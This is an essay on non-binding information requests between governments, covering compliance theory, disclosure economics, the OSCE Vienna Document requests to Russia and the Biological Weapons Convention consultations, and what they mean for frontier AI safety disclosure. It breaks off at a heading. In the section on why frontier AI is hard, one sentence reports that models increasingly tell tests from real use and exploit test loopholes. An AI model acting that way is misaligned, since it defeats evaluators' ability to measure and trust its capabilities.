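# Non-binding information requests in international regimes and frontier AI safety disclosure

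## What a non-binding information request is and why anyone answers one

In international affairs, an information request is a question that a government, or a body acting for a group of governments, asks another government or a company under an agreed procedure. Governments use these requests to ask about troop movements, disease outbreaks, trade measures and, since 2023, the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of the procedures add a consultation, which is a meeting or exchange where the party that received the question explains itself to the others. A request is non-binding if it creates no legal duty to answer, so a government that ignores one faces no fine or court order.

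Governments keep setting up these procedures partly because penalties are hard to use. In *On Compliance*, an article on why states keep their treaties, Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out that military and economic sanctions are costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom impose them. Requesting information is much easier. Whether a request produces anything useful depends on how the procedure works and on what the recipient stands to gain or lose by replying.

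### The parts of a request

In a hypothetical case, a government's air-monitoring stations detect a banned refrigerant gas drifting in from across the border, and officials want to know whether a factory there is leaking it. Someone must settle seven things before the officials can ask.

| Part of the request | Choices for the drafters | In the refrigerant case |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member, only an affected member, or a central secretariat | Any state whose stations detected the gas |
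| Trigger | A fixed date, a suspicious event, or no reason at all | A reading above an agreed level |
| Who must answer | A government, a company, or both | The government on whose soil the factory stands |
| Subject of the question | A standard form or an open question | Output and leaks at one named plant over the past year |
| Deadline | Hours, weeks, months or none | Thirty days |
| Who sees the answer | The asking party, all members, or the public | All members |
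| Escalation step | A meeting, a site visit, a published report, or nothing | A meeting of all members within two weeks |

How hostile a request feels depends on what prompts it. No member is embarrassed to receive a form that every member fills in each April. But if a state may ask only when it suspects something, asking is already an accusation, and officials will hesitate to do it.

A missing deadline weakens a request more than it seems to, because without one the other side is never late, and a government can remain "in the process of preparing a reply" for years. The escalation step, meaning whatever the procedure lets the asking party do after silence or a poor answer, also matters because it is usually a non-binding procedure's only substitute for a penalty. Often it consists of raising the question at a meeting with other governments instead of in a private letter.

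A government may be franker if its reply is kept private, but then third parties cannot compare the reply with what they know.

Also, in the refrigerant case, the government must answer but the factory's owner knows how much gas escaped, so the government may have to ask the owner.

### Three kinds of duty

People tend to call all such arrangements "voluntary", and the word covers three quite different legal situations.

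Sometimes the party that receives a request for information has no duty to answer. An AI company, for example, could have declined without breaking any promise when the British government asked about the company's safety policies in 2023.

A politically binding duty is a commitment between governments that has no legal force. One example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between the Cold War blocs on security and human rights. Chayes and Chayes noted that, under its own terms, it has no legal force. They nonetheless thought it was a mistake to call such agreements merely aspirational, and they credited the major human rights texts, including Helsinki, with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Political commitments can also fail when they are most needed. In 2022, Russia did not answer a request about its troops, despite having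 made a political commitment to do so.

The remaining case is an unenforced duty, a legal obligation to answer with no penalty for failing to do so. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to report their annual consumption of the refrigerants known as CFCs. Four years after the signing, according to Chayes and Chayes, only about half the members had fully done so. The other parties set up a group of experts rather than punish anyone. The group found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries without the technical knowledge to collect the data. The treaty's members and secretariat then worked to close the gap, with some success.

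So under a legal duty alone, roughly half of those who owed reports submitted complete ones. A legal duty does still add a formal remedy, since under the general law of treaties a state may suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, if the other side commits a material breach. Parties to a political promise have no such formal remedy, though a disappointed party can stop keeping its own half of the bargain.

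### Reasons to answer and reasons to keep quiet

Reputation is the reason that writers on treaties mention most readily, but it rarely works alone. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned all commercial trade in ivory. Japan, a major buyer, had a legal right to opt out but stayed in. The head of its Environment Agency said the aim was "to avoid isolation in the international community". Chayes and Chayes, who recount the case, add that the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and that Japan would probably have lost the chance to host the treaty's next meeting, so it is hard to say how much reputation influenced the decision.

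Reciprocity works when each side will eventually want information from the other, as two armies facing each other across a border do. It mostly doesn't apply to a company that receives a government questionnaire, because the company has no comparable question to ask in return.

A party with an innocent explanation has good reason to give it. If a neighbour mistakes a military exercise for an attack, it may mobilise, and writing a two-page reply is much less trouble than dealing with a mobilisation. Only parties with nothing to hide have this motive to answer, which is one reason silence attracts suspicion.

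Companies in particular may answer because they fear something stricter. Chayes and Chayes describe how, under President Nixon, Japanese steel makers agreed to limit their sales to the United States. Washington imposed no official quota, but the steel makers could well have expected one if they had not "volunteered". Limiting sales is a larger concession than sharing information, but a company deciding whether to fill in a safety questionnaire faces the same choice of cooperating voluntarily or risking a binding rule later.

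Governments also answer out of routine, which may be a stronger motive than the others. They have limited time for making decisions, and their ministries run on standard procedures. Once a treaty adds a yearly form to an official's tasks, the official tends to complete it without anyone reconsidering whether this serves the national interest.

Parties also have solid reasons not to answer. A truthful answer may reveal a military secret or contain an admission that a plaintiff's lawyer can use in court. Competitors will read anything a company publishes for regulators and customers. Some parties don't reply because they have nobody with the time or skill to write the answer. Chayes and Chayes call states' general record on treaty reporting disappointing and attribute it to low domestic priority and understaffed bureaucracies. Other governments tend to forgive such lapses as technical. This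 tolerance is humane, but a state with something to hide can exploit it by claiming the same lack of staff.

### Dialogue or easy demands

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether talk without penalties changes what states do. Chayes and Chayes lead the side that its critics named the managerial school. They concede that no one can measure how often states in general keep their agreements, so it is only a working assumption that states mostly comply, or that they break their word whenever it suits them. They find the first assumption more useful for improving compliance. Wilful defiance also seems rare to them, and they cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of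 whether to comply.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to vague treaty language, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, or the time that social and economic change takes. Their remedy is "jawboning", in which the other parties demand reasons for the suspect conduct, examine those reasons in one forum after another, and reject the ones that do not hold up. A state can clear itself with a decent explanation, but without one it eventually has to choose between obeying the rule and openly flouting it, "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". An information request begins this process, much of which takes place in consultations.

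Their main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 permitted early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one was some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast over Soviet land. For years Soviet officials maintained that it tracked objects in space. American officials kept raising the matter, sometimes at the highest level, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, but it did tie progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so giving a bad explanation had consequences for the Soviet side. A radar of that size is also hard to hide. If the United States had not made that link, or if the radar had been easy to hide, the same conversation might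 have gone on indefinitely.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but deny that high compliance shows the lack of punishment to be harmless. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in her own district, where the board has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut none. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

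A count of mistakes therefore means little without a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues propose depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to show why deeper treaties should need stronger punishment. Two states each have tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get larger. The only punishment is for the injured state to withdraw its own cut for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

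Their historical evidence fits this fairly well. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet arms agreement, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Economists who studied the Montreal Protocol concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the reductions it required. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made deep cuts and had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. Their reply is reasonable, but it also excludes the best counterexamples to their thesis.

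Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could watch the captains, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks from oil, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities can easily check for a tank. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner around $20,000 a day. Easier checks and the threat of detention arrived together, so we can't tell from this case which one raised compliance.

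For information requests, the argument of Downs and colleagues is mainly a reason to be wary of high response rates, because everyone replies to an easy questionnaire. The two schools predict different things. If Chayes and Chayes are right, many parties that have not replied will start to answer once they get help, time or a clearer question. If Downs and colleagues are right, replies will become fewer or vaguer as the questions reach facts that respondents would rather keep private, and help with the paperwork will make no difference.

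### Why silence can look like bad news

Economists have another reason to expect answers, which depends on neither goodwill nor a treaty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) both develop it for sellers. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about his product, but he cannot misreport, because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows that a salesman with good data would show it, so she assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by showing everything.

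Suppose five AI developers have safety practices that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a scale that everyone accepts. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. The audience, such as customers, regulators or the press, assumes that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group.

If all five developers, with scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, keep quiet, the audience assumes each has the average score of 50. The developers at 90 and 70 therefore do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer at 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer at 30 also publishes. The audience can then work out that the last developer's score is 10, so that developer gains nothing by either publishing or keeping quiet.

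Publishing is rarely free, though. Staff have to write the document, lawyers have to read it, and rivals learn from it. Let the total cost be 15 points. The developer at 50 still publishes, because it nets 35 that way and would get only 30 by joining the silent group. The developer at 30 would net 15 by publishing and gets 20 by staying silent beside the developer at 10. Both stay silent. The audience then underrates one of them by 10 points and overrates the other by the same amount. Other costs give other dividing lines:

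| Cost of disclosure, in points | Developers that disclose | Score the audience gives the silent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 10 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 90, 70, 50 | 20 |
| Between 20 and 30 | 90, 70 | 30 |
| Between 30 and 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Above 40 | None | 50 |

These figures assume that the audience rates silent developers higher when a better one joins them. If the audience were instead convinced that only the very worst developers stay silent, it would rate any silent developer at 10, and the developer at 30 would prefer to publish at a cost of 15. Such expectations can sustain a custom of answering, which can presumably collapse if a few respectable firms stop answering and the expectations change.

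The argument works only if the answers can be checked. If they can't, the developer at 10 can claim 90, and so can all the others. The audience learns to ignore the claims and rates everyone at 50, which is 40 points too low for the best developer and 40 too high for the worst. Something similar happened with American missile defence in the 1980s. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based system without breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against a set of internal rules. Chayes and Chayes believe the unit worked conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and an outsider could not necessarily see the design limits that kept a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union.

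Vague answers are a milder form of the problem. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can make reports that are true but nearly uninformative, as a developer would by announcing that its score was between 10 and 100. A sceptical buyer assumes the score is 10. But she has to notice that the report is vague, which takes expertise when it is a long technical document.

The argument also weakens if the audience cannot tell whether a silent developer has the information at all. Assume again that disclosure has no drawback apart from what it reveals, and add five developers with the same spread of practices and an average of 50 that never ran the tests and so have nothing to publish. If the developers at 30 and 10 also stay silent, the audience cannot tell them from the five that never tested. The seven silent developers average about 41, so the audience rates both higher than it would if they published.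 A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to test. A good request therefore asks which tests the developer ran before asking for the results, so that an answer of "we did not test" is recorded.

Requests about accidents reverse this logic. Where developers customarily report only bad news, silence suggests a clean record, so outsiders cannot tell a developer that conceals an accident from one that had none.

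### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies train these models and hold the test results, security records and training logs, while governments mostly talk to other governments. Chayes and Chayes describe the same gap in pollution treaties, where a state promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent but power stations and drivers emit it, so the state has to pass laws, write regulations and send inspectors before anything changes. Even rich states lose track of what their companies do. International inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably among the countries most willing and able to control such exports.

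A government that is asked about a model built on its territory may not know the answer. If it has no legal power to demand one from the company, it can only ask the company to answer voluntarily. That was still the common situation at the start of 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment of AI safety that drew on more than a hundred experts, found that most AI risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are companies' own policies on which risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous threshold, so they show what a company intends to do but not necessarily what it has found.

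Much of the information outsiders want is sensitive. Details of a training method are worth money to a rival. A precise account of how far a model can assist a cyberattack would interest other governments' defence ministries as well as their safety officials, and might help an attacker. The five developers therefore have a lot to lose by disclosing, especially when the facts are the ones that matter most. This may well be true of careful developers too, so their silence is hard to distinguish from that of careless ones.

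No agreed scale from 0 to 100 exists either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that nobody yet knows how to build safety tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's result considerably. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that these tests cannot certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release and even an honest developer can give a wrong answer.

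A government has a better chance of checking an answer about how much computation went into training a model than an answer about the model's safety, because the amount of computation is a number and depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues count this among the reasons most treaty proposals use computation as the first filter for risky models. But the government learns less from an answer about computation, which is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

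### Four measures

Four measures allow a comparison between procedures as different as a military hotline and a corporate questionnaire.

The response rate is the share of recipients who replied at all. It is the easiest figure to find, but the example of the school orchestras shows why it is also the easiest to misread.

Substance is the share of recipients who gave a substantive answer, meaning one that addresses the question with checkable facts that were not already public. It can be much lower than the response rate. If a secretariat writes to twenty governments, sixteen reply, and four of the replies contain anything new and checkable, the response rate is 80 percent and the rate of substantive answers is 20 percent. The second rate should be calculated from all twenty governments, because if it counted only those that replied, the procedure would look better each time an evasive government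 stopped replying.

Accuracy measures whether the facts in the answer were true. The naval powers of the 1920s agreed at Washington to limit their warships and announced the sizes of the ships they built. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded the announced size by 20 percent. Those announcements would still score well on response rate and apparent substance. Evidence of this kind often surfaces decades later, if at all, and where there is none, accuracy should be recorded as "unknown".

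Speed is the time between the question and the answer, and it should be compared with both the deadline and how fast the event unfolds. An outbreak report can meet an agreed thirty-day deadline and still reach a neighbouring country's health ministry three weeks after the first infected traveller enters that country.

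## The Vienna Document: asking Russia about its troops, 2021 to 2022

A large military exercise looks much like preparation for an attack when seen from across a border. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Canada, has an agreement meant to help governments tell the two apart. The current version, *Vienna Document 2011*, took effect on 1 December 2011 and describes its commitments as politically binding.

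Most of the agreement concerns routine information. The states exchange data on their armed forces every year, give notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, and invite observers to the largest exercises. Chapter III covers troop movements that worry a neighbour despite these measures.

### The procedure

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises the opening steps in paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document. A state concerned about another's "unusual and unscheduled" military activity outside normal peacetime locations may ask for an explanation. It gives the reason for its concern and, as far as it can, the type and place of the activity. The other state has 48 hours to answer and add any other relevant information. If the answer is inadequate, the first state may call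 a consultation, to be held within another 48 hours. Other interested states may join.

The last step is a joint meeting of the Permanent Council, which handles political matters, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military ones. All 57 states sit on both bodies. The meeting may recommend ways to calm the situation and stop the activity.

The Vienna Document's procedure is strong on paper for a request without penalties. The deadline is short, every member sees the question, and the escalation steps follow within days. But no neutral body decides whether an activity is unusual, and because the OSCE works by consensus, the state under suspicion can block any recommendation about itself.

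### April 2021

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved forces towards Ukraine. The United States estimated that 15,000 to 25,000 additional troops had gone to Crimea or closer to the Ukrainian border. On 7 April Ukraine sent Russia a request under Chapter III and copied all the other states. The OSCE's *81e séance (spéciale) commune du Conseil permanent* (2021), the journal of the joint meeting that ended the procedure, includes the delegations' accounts of the following week.

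Russia replied on 9 April. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry, quoted in Rubryka's *Confirmation of intentions to continue military pressure* (2021), complained that the reply contained no substantive information and said only that Russia "doesn't conduct such activities". Ukraine called a consultation for the next day. Thirty-nine states took part, but Russia stayed away. The others asked their questions anyway, and Sweden, which chaired the OSCE that year, circulated them in a report.

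A Russian delegate attended the joint meeting on 14 April, held by video, and explained more than the written reply apparently had. The delegate said the troops were finishing their planned winter training on Russian territory and that the details were on the Defence Ministry's website. Russia defended its short reply as matching the credibility of Ukraine's questions, and opposed any decision or recommendation. In its statement for the meeting, the United States regretted Russia's absence, presumably because the statement had been written beforehand. The British and Canadian delegations had noticed a Russian on the call.

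Russia argued that none of its activity was large enough to require notice, so it had nothing to explain. The United States answered that paragraph 16 also applies below the thresholds. It added that Russia had declared more than 17,000 troops in Crimea alone, and that even part of that force in the field would exceed the 9,000-troop threshold.

Russia did agree to one check, a Swiss inspection in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near the Ukrainian border, according to *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023). Inspections fall under a different part of the Vienna Document and let outsiders see for themselves. Rosa-Hernández also writes that Russia refused to respond to Ukraine's inquiry, but this can't be literally right, since Ukraine itself gave the date of the reply.

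A few weeks later, Russia's own figures made its assurances look even less credible. At the joint meeting, its delegation had described routine, low-intensity exercises with a minimum of troops and weapons. The US Mission to the OSCE, in *On Russia’s Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (2021), quoted the chief of the Russian General Staff as saying the recent activity had involved 300,000 servicemen and about 900 aircraft. He may have been counting exercises far from Ukraine, but the total is hard to describe as minimal.

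### February 2022

By the following winter the build-up was larger, and Russia had stopped allowing visits like the Swiss one. In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect Russian military activity. Russia declined, citing Covid-19, and then announced that it would host no more inspections.

Lithuania, also acting for Latvia and Estonia, requested information from Belarus about Union Resolve 2022, an exercise that had brought Russian troops into Belarus. Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to fall under the reporting rules. Defense News (2022) reported on 11 February that Estonia called this reply "insufficient".

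Belarus still attended the consultation on 14 February, but said that its presence "should not be construed as support" for using the procedure (Belarus's Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the delegation of Belarus*, 2022). The delegation listed its earlier disclosures, including two statements to the Forum, two written notifications, briefings for military attachés and press tours. It had invited Lithuania and Latvia to observe the exercise and said that neither had replied. It also complained that its neighbours had quoted its answer to the press before responding through diplomatic channels, and suspected that they would have escalated whatever it answered.

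The European Union gave Belarus some credit for talking, but said that Belarus had not been open enough about the numbers, size and scope of its activities, or about unspecified "border security measures" near Ukraine.

Ukraine sent its second request to Russia on 11 February, so the reply was due on Sunday the 13th. The two rounds compare as follows.

| Step | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's request | 7 April | 11 February |
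| Russia's reply | 9 April | Date uncertain |
| Consultation | 10 April, 39 states, Russia absent | 15 February, 44 states, Russia absent |
| Joint meeting | 14 April, Russia present | 18 February, Russia absent |

Even the date of the 2022 consultation varies between documents. The journal of the second joint meeting, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), includes a Ukrainian statement that dates the consultation to 16 February, while the EU, Canada and Bulgaria give the 15th. The Russian news agency TASS also gave the 15th in *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*, so that date is almost certainly right.

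### Did Russia reply in 2022?

Ukraine said Russia had failed to respond. According to Akarinohon's *Vienna Document*, Russia missed the 48-hour deadline, and on 13 February Ukraine asked for an emergency meeting at which Russia could respond. This source is weak because it is a copy of an encyclopaedia article.

Russia's Foreign Ministry gave a different account in a statement that Embassy Life published in translation as *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry, Mikhail Zakharova*. The ministry said it could have ignored the request because Ukraine had described Crimea as "temporarily occupied", but it had still answered that Russia was conducting no "unusual" activity near Ukraine and that there were no grounds for using Chapter III. According to the ministry, Ukraine asked for the consultation only after this answer. On 14 February Russia sent another note,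 refusing to attend either that consultation or a joint meeting.

Statements from Russia's critics suggest that Russia did reply. Canada told the OSCE meeting that "Russia's response" had made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns, and Germany, speaking also for France, said that Russia "did not reply properly". These governments had no reason to invent a reply. The claim that Russia did not answer is therefore true only if a reply without information doesn't count as an answer.

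The reply does well on only one of the four measures, response rate. Both requests to Russia and the one to Belarus received replies, a rate of 100 percent.

Russia scores zero on substance. Ukraine asked how many troops were involved, which units they belonged to and what major weapons they had. Other states later asked who commanded them and when they would go home, and the United States asked whether Russia planned an amphibious landing. Russia supplied none of this information and used part of its reply to accuse Ukraine of massing forces on the other side. Belarus did provide notifications and offer observation, so a lenient grader might record one substantive answer out of three.

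A denial of "unusual" military activity is hard to disprove because the word is vague. But in its note of 14 February, Russia also denied any significant military activity that it had to report, which was false on any ordinary reading. Four days later, Ukraine estimated that 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border or in Crimea. The American estimate was 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, though it also counted internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Both estimates are more than ten times the notification threshold. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

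It is not known how quickly Russia replied. Lithuania complained that Russia had not given concrete answers in a timely way, but the order of events in the Russian account would put the reply at or near the deadline. The timing hardly matters, since Ukraine would have learned no more from the same denial if it had come sooner.

Russia could send such a reply because it claimed the right to decide for itself whether the procedure applied. Sweden objected that the Vienna Document gives the responding state no "interpretive precedence". If a neighbour is worried, Sweden argued, the responding state must try in good faith to clarify and cannot rule that the worry is unfounded. Sweden's reading seems better, because if a state can cancel a request by calling its own conduct normal, requests are useless against the states most likely to abuse that power. But nobody at the OSCE had the power to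 settle the disagreement. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes modelling confidence-building measures for military AI on the Vienna Document. That proposal faces the same problem, as do the negotiators of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents.

### A failure with some uses

Belarus told the consultation of 14 February that past attempts to use the mechanism had brought no benefit and had led to further escalation. Ukraine told the joint meeting that the recommendations of April 2021 had produced no significant de-escalation and that Russia would most likely ignore any new ones. The procedure failed as a way to obtain information or slow the approach of war.

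Rosa-Hernández agrees that the Vienna Document did little to prevent the invasion, but notes that its drafters did not design it to. In her view, it helped Ukraine and the NATO countries document their suspicions and call out the build-up in public. There is evidence for this. On the day of the April 2021 consultation, France, Germany and Poland publicly criticised Russia's absence, according to The Hill's *Western countries knock Russia for not attending talks on Ukraine* (2021). In February 2022, more than twenty delegations spoke at the joint meeting, and several repeated written questions that Russia had left unanswered.

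Alex Tiersky, an adviser at a US government commission on the OSCE, told Defense News on the day of Ukraine's second request that he expected a "duplicitous" answer. He thought the request was still worth making because it would show that other states had tried diplomacy and would expose Russia's attempts to blame them for the crisis. An accusation probably carries more weight when the accuser has first asked for information under a rule that the accused accepted.

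It is difficult to say how much more. The United States was already publishing its own troop estimates and warning that Russia might stage a pretext for war, so it didn't need a Vienna Document procedure to accuse Russia. The demand for reasons was also backed by less pressure than Washington's demands over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In February 2022 the EU threatened "massive consequences" for an attack but none for silence, and Russia flouted the rule.

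### What silence told the others

Ukraine's Foreign Ministry called Russia's refusal in April 2021 a "confirmation of Russia's intentions to continue military pressure". Ukraine's delegation reminded the OSCE meeting that Russia had also withheld its reasons for massing troops in 2014, and had then occupied Crimea. In 2022 Canada asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true. Both countries were using the economists' disclosure argument, which treats a refusal to disclose as a sign of bad news.

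But a state that only wants to frighten its neighbour also has a reason not to answer. Tiersky thought Moscow was trying to "maximize instability and unpredictability" to win concessions or a battlefield advantage. A frank answer would have undermined that effort whether or not Russia planned to attack.

Silence is strong evidence of a planned attack only where peaceful states usually answer. Suppose that 30 of every 100 troop build-ups end in an attack, and that a state planning one never answers. If 56 of the other 70 states are bluffing and also keep quiet, then 86 states are silent and 30 of them will attack, so silence raises the estimated risk from 30 percent to only 35 percent. If just 14 of the 70 keep quiet, the risk given silence is 30 out of 44, or 68 percent.

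Russia's record looks more like the first case. In both years it denied unusual activity and skipped the consultation, but it launched a full-scale invasion only after the second refusal. In 2021 it let Swiss inspectors in and spoke at the joint meeting, and in 2022 it did neither. This change was arguably a better warning than the denial, although two episodes are very few to reason from, and governments with satellites had stronger evidence anyway.

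### Earlier uses

The procedure might work better between states that trust each other more, but the record is too limited to show it. Belarus's Foreign Ministry lists several earlier uses in 1991, one in 1999, three in 2008, and several more in 2014 and 2021. It says none of them helped, but Belarus was defending itself when it drew up the list, so that verdict deserves some suspicion.

The cases recorded in any detail all involve hostility between states. In 1999 Belarus itself questioned a number of states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Belarus says that some of them ignored it and that it never obtained the information it needed. If its account is right, Russia was not the first to ignore a Chapter III request. Georgia and Russia both used the procedure around the time of their 2008 war, which led to several meetings. In 2014 Ukraine used another part of Chapter III to invite unarmed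 OSCE personnel to its own territory, starting in Odesa. They went but could not enter Crimea.

Rosa-Hernández says the Vienna Document worked between Ukraine, Georgia, Moldova and others, as well as between Russia and NATO, but gives no example of a request that resolved a concern, though such examples may exist. Friendly governments can also simply phone each other, so a formal request would be a sign that relations were already bad.

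### The annual data exchange

States complied much better with the yearly exchange of military data than with Chapter III requests. Both rest on the same political promise, but the yearly return carries no accusation. For the 2023 exchange, 50 of the 57 states reported normally and four were late, according to Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*. About 95 percent of states therefore supplied data. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had submitted nothing for years.

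Russia, the remaining state, confirmed in March 2023 that it was withholding data that had been due by 15 December. Its delegation in Vienna blamed the Czech Republic, which had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had said it would not take part. The delegation argued that both would get any figures Russia sent to the other states. Ukraine did submit data, but late. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had already said that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. The Foreign Ministry maintained that Russia did "not renounce its obligations" and that its actions would depend on what other countries did. The United States and other Western states submitted their data for 2023 anyway, and Russia still had access to it.

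## The Biological Weapons Convention: consultations and yearly declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids its members, 184 states by 2022, to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, and a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary-looking vaccine plant, so compliance is harder to check than Russia's statements to the OSCE states, which could partly check them by counting tanks from satellites. Members that suspect one another have two ways to get information. Article V obliges them to consult when a problem arises, but a state that consults badly faces no penalty. Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and, later, past weapons programmes. They have no legal duty to send these, though many regard it as a political obligation.

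### The duty to consult

Under Article V, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" with the treaty. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention confronting false allegations and disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces this wording to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor. The BWC's negotiators copied the consultation language but left out the Seabed Treaty's provision that lets any member verify compliance by its own means or with help from others.

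Members added a procedure later, at the conferences they hold about every five years to review the treaty. Since 1991, a state has been able to request a formal consultative meeting through Britain, the United States or Russia, the three depositaries that look after the treaty's paperwork. The depositaries must hold a preparatory meeting within 30 days and the formal one within 60. Members have also agreed several times that a state accused of a breach should give a specific and timely response. They set no deadline for the response, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is specific enough.

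According to Zanders, the international lawyer Jozef Goldblat thought in 1972 that direct consultation was "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries that were at war or otherwise not cooperating. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings since the treaty took effect in 1975, both about accusations between hostile governments.

### Cuba and the insects, 1997

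In December 1996 Cuban officials in Matanzas province found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that eats crops. Cuba linked it to an American anti-narcotics aircraft that had released a cloud of some substance while crossing the island, with permission, on 21 October. On 26 December Cuba's Foreign Ministry asked the United States to explain.

The United States replied 38 days later that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had turned on his smoke generator to mark his position. *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an earlier article by Zanders in The Trench, describes what happened next. Cuba took its complaint to the UN Secretary-General, and the State Department called it "deliberate disinformation". Cuba rejected the smoke explanation in June and asked Russia on 30 June to convene a formal meeting.

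It was unclear whether the treaty covered insects, since the negotiators had dropped a draft clause that mentioned "infestation". The governments with doubts, including the United States, agreed to hear the complaint without settling that question.

Eighty-one member states attended the meeting, which opened in Geneva on 25 August, 56 days after the request. Cuba and the United States had only the first of the three days to argue their cases. Cuba asked for an investigation, and the United States objected that it had already explained itself. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said afterwards that both the flight and the infestation were clear but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them.

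The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members considered matters unresolved, while others held that the duty to consult "had been fulfilled by the holding of the formal consultative meeting". On the second view, a state meets its obligation by attending. As a compromise, members could send written comments by 27 September, and twelve did. The journalist Tamayo counted ten, of which eight came from Western states that called the charge false or unproven. China and Vietnam said they could draw no definite conclusion. In December Soutar wrote to all members that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

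Zanders doubts that more time would have changed the outcome, because a finding needed the consent of every participant, including Cuba and the United States. More evidence might at least have narrowed the dispute. The United States made a testable claim, that the equipment on the plane produced smoke. But Cuba does not seem to have challenged it to prove that the equipment could not spread insects, and the United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis of the insects' origin. Cuba then let the matter drop, and Zanders credits the meeting with managing the conflict, if not with resolving it. Outsiders could learn very little from the meeting. As Think Global Health's *Strengthening Biological Weapons Convention's Contributions to Global Health Security* points out, the members published the procedural report but withheld the statements, evidence and rebuttals.

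### Laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

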